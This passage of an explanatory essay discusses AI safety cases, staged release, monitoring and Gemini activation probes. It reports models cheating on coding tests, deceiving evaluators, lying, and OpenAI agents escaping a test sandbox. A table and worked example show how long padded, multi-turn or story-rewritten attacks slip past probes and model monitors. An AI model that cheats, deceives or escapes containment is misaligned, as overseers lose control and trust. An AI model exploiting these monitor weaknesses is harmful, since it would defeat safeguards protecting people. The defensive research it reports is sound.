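A developer can also limit its claims about a system to certain conditions. Makers of automated vehicles, for example, specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. A company might limit its cars to mapped city streets, speeds below 40 miles an hour and weather without snow. Its tests then need to cover only those conditions, as long as the cars don't drive themselves outside them.

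Safety cases already limit their claims to a particular context. The UK AI Security Institute's definition, which Anthropic adopts, covers only "a given application in a given environment", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the claim to a given context.

A limit protects people only if something enforces it. A car can check its location and the weather, but a chat assistant accepts any text, so its developer needs a filter that recognizes requests outside the permitted range. Suppose again that 1% of inputs are of a new kind and the system fails on 5% of them, which adds 0.05 percentage points to its failure rate. A filter that misses 10% of these inputs would reduce the increase to 0.005 points, but one that misses 88% would reduce it only to 0.044 points.

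Developers can limit what a system can do more easily than what people can ask of it. An assistant without email access can't send an email, whatever the prompt. Even these limits can fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Limits also make a general-purpose assistant less useful, since people value it partly for tasks its developers never planned for.

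### Learning from a gradual release

In a staged release, the developer gives a system to a few users first and widens access only if the results are good. This tests the system under the early users' own conditions. In the same example, 6,000 early uses with the same share of new inputs would probably include a failure, although 100,000 trials of the old kind revealed none.

Earlier traffic can also be a good guide to the prompts the next model will receive. When Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's failures, using older prompts would not by itself have thrown any forecast off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

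OpenAI now organizes its work in stages, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It first trains and tests a model in isolated environments, then lets employees use it for practical work, and finally releases it to outside people and organizations. The model needs a safety review before each wider stage.

Gradual release works badly for failures that are very rare or that must not happen even once. The developer discovers a new kind of failure by letting it happen, which is acceptable for a corrupted file but not for the failures Yudkowsky has in mind. Early users may also draw out less of a model's capability than later users do. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier OpenAI policy, argues that evaluators should assume others will draw out more capability than they can demonstrate, and should set their thresholds accordingly.

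A more capable model makes the problem harder, because people may find uses for it that don't appear in the old model's traffic or in the first weeks after the new model's release. People come to trust a model gradually, and may not ask it to run a company's payroll until it has handled smaller tasks well. By the time a new use becomes common, many people may already have access to the model.

New capabilities can also appear between evaluations. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. According to the essay, an increase of threefold or less could conceivably change a model's risks. A developer who evaluated only after larger increases could miss the change.

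Monitoring may become less reliable just as developers depend on it more. OpenAI has found that its models get harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, propose that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model.

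OpenAI wants to base these thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If the other evaluations also missed those gains, a model could become more capable without triggering a review.

### The case for continuing to iterate

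Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is optimistic about working through these problems as they arise. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he recalls that the technology's direction was much less certain in 2022, when he first explained his optimism. Since then, developers have greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Some theories of how AI could go wrong predict that models will become agents, learn to pursue unintended goals and turn deceptive in the process. Leike says it wasn't obvious in advance that models would stay aligned through this expansion.

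He also lists warning signs from early models that had a lot of this training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was prone to cheating on coding tests, o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and o3 lied a lot. Even so, he thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes his caution that the problem isn't solved yet and that people have to keep working on it. It also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, who thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it.

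*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) says that as models have become more capable, they have also become more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their written specifications. But the post judges this improvement too small for the higher stakes that come with greater capability. Despite its title, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned.

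Much of the disagreement with Yudkowsky depends on how abruptly conditions change. If capability and responsibility grow gradually, each model is a trial of the methods that developers will use on the next one, and early failures do little enough harm that developers can learn from them. The cheating and lying on Leike's list are consistent with this view, since people noticed them before they caused a catastrophe. If some future model can suddenly do much more harm, the record of correcting weaker models comes from a different distribution, and it includes only the failures that someone noticed. The good behavior of today's models is compatible with both views.

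### Detectors that read Gemini's internals

Looking inside a model might seem to avoid the problem, because its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, are the same in a test and in real use. Kramár and colleagues trained activation probes, small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes as it processes text, to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model check every conversation could double the cost of a service, whereas a probe reuses numbers the first model has already computed.

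The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but set every alarm threshold using short prompts alone. When setting the thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They then tested the probes on new kinds of prompts, including long attacks made by inserting harmful requests into large amounts of ordinary code. Harmless long prompts, made in a similar way, averaged more than 900,000 tokens (short pieces of text), while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000.

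The table compares five of the probes with two language models that read the text itself. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
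| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 | 1.2 |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading the text | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 41.8 | 0.2 |

The linear probe missed nearly all the long attacks because of how it combines its evidence. It gives each of the $n$ tokens a score, calculated from that token's activations $x_j$ and a set of learned weights $w$, and takes the average:

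$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j.$$

Suppose the probe scores each token of a 100-token attack at 10 and every harmless token at −1, and raises an alarm when the average is above zero. In a 500-token prompt, the average is 1.2, so the probe detects the attack. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses it. The attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but it still averages over the whole prompt.

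Kramár and colleagues fixed most of this without training on long prompts. Their rolling-window probe averages over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so the surrounding code can't dilute the signal from an attack. It missed only 3% of long attacks. The activations for long prompts must still have contained the warning signal, and averaging over the whole prompt had hidden it. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

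Using the highest score can cause more false alarms, because a longer harmless prompt has more chances to score highly. The MultiMax probe, which relies on single high-scoring tokens, caught almost all long attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts.

Having a language model read the text was not reliable either. Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well on long prompts as on short ones, but the smaller Flash Lite missed 11% of attacks in short prompts and 55% in long ones. Every detector in the table also missed at least a fifth of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

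Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The researchers recommend pairing a probe with a language model, so that the probe decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to the model. One such pair sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide. The main experiments test whether a detector works for one kind of misuse, not whether Gemini itself is safe.

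### Knowledge that would justify extrapolation

Developers can build a probe without understanding the model. They find a pattern in the activations that accompanies attacks in one set of examples, then check whether it also does in another. This is a behavioral test of the probe, and distribution shift can undermine it like any other behavioral test.

Anyone who studied the averaging formula could have predicted, before testing a long prompt, that enough harmless text would drown out an attack. The prediction also applies to lengths nobody has tested, because the formula is the same at every length.

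Engineers can sometimes make similar predictions about the safety of ordinary software. If the last step of an insulin pump's program reduces any dose above 10 units to 10, an engineer can tell from the code that no input will make the program command a larger dose.

For a language model, an equally useful account would have to cover every route by which the model could produce the behavior, since explaining one route doesn't rule out another. It would also have to predict which inputs activate each route, including untested inputs. Researchers could then check the account by altering parts of the model and seeing whether its behavior changed as predicted.

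No one appears to have such an account of a large language model. For example, when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of concepts such as fake content, the model sometimes misbehaved more. This is evidence that the representations affect its behavior, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Evidence about a model's internals also depends on a test distribution, because researchers usually find representations by running the model on chosen inputs and can overlook a component that none of those inputs activates.

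Anthropic thinks mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It wants a safety case to be a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

OpenAI is trying to build such arguments from several kinds of evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL training run. OpenAI aspires to make these full safety cases, but says the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. Yudkowsky describes a similar difficulty but draws a more pessimistic conclusion from it.

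The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures:

- Developers check training data and graders so that training doesn't reward cheating.
- They track whether models recognize tests, and set thresholds that block further work.
- They use versions of the model from the training run to attack its own sandbox (the isolated environment that contains it), and fix any gaps they find.
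- They run a live monitor that can alert a person on call and pause the run automatically.
- They store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trust them after an incident.

None of these measures requires knowing how the model computes its answers. Even so, containment and monitoring partly address the argument from unforeseen conditions, because a sandbox can block a harmful action that no test anticipated. But the guidelines cover only RL training, when developers can cut a model off from the outside world, and not its later use by staff or the public.

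Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. On short attacks, the attention probe missed 10% and Flash Lite missed 11%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 1% of attacks. On long attacks, the same calculation gives 49%, because one change in the inputs weakened both detectors. A safety case therefore has to address whether a single new condition could defeat several safeguards at once.

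By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was training frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As access widens, alignment and controls in the surrounding system matter more. Evidence about alignment is therefore most important in deployment, where conditions are hardest to foresee.

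Outside organizations will examine some of this evidence. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four of them in November 2026. Apollo Research will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
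- Their reasoning would reveal it.

The claim about training adds evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests, but a model can learn things its trainers never meant to reward.

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest RL run that existing tests and monitors may have missed, and Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, will mainly help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Thezvi welcomes the assessments but says the access is far less than the employee-level access Altman promised.
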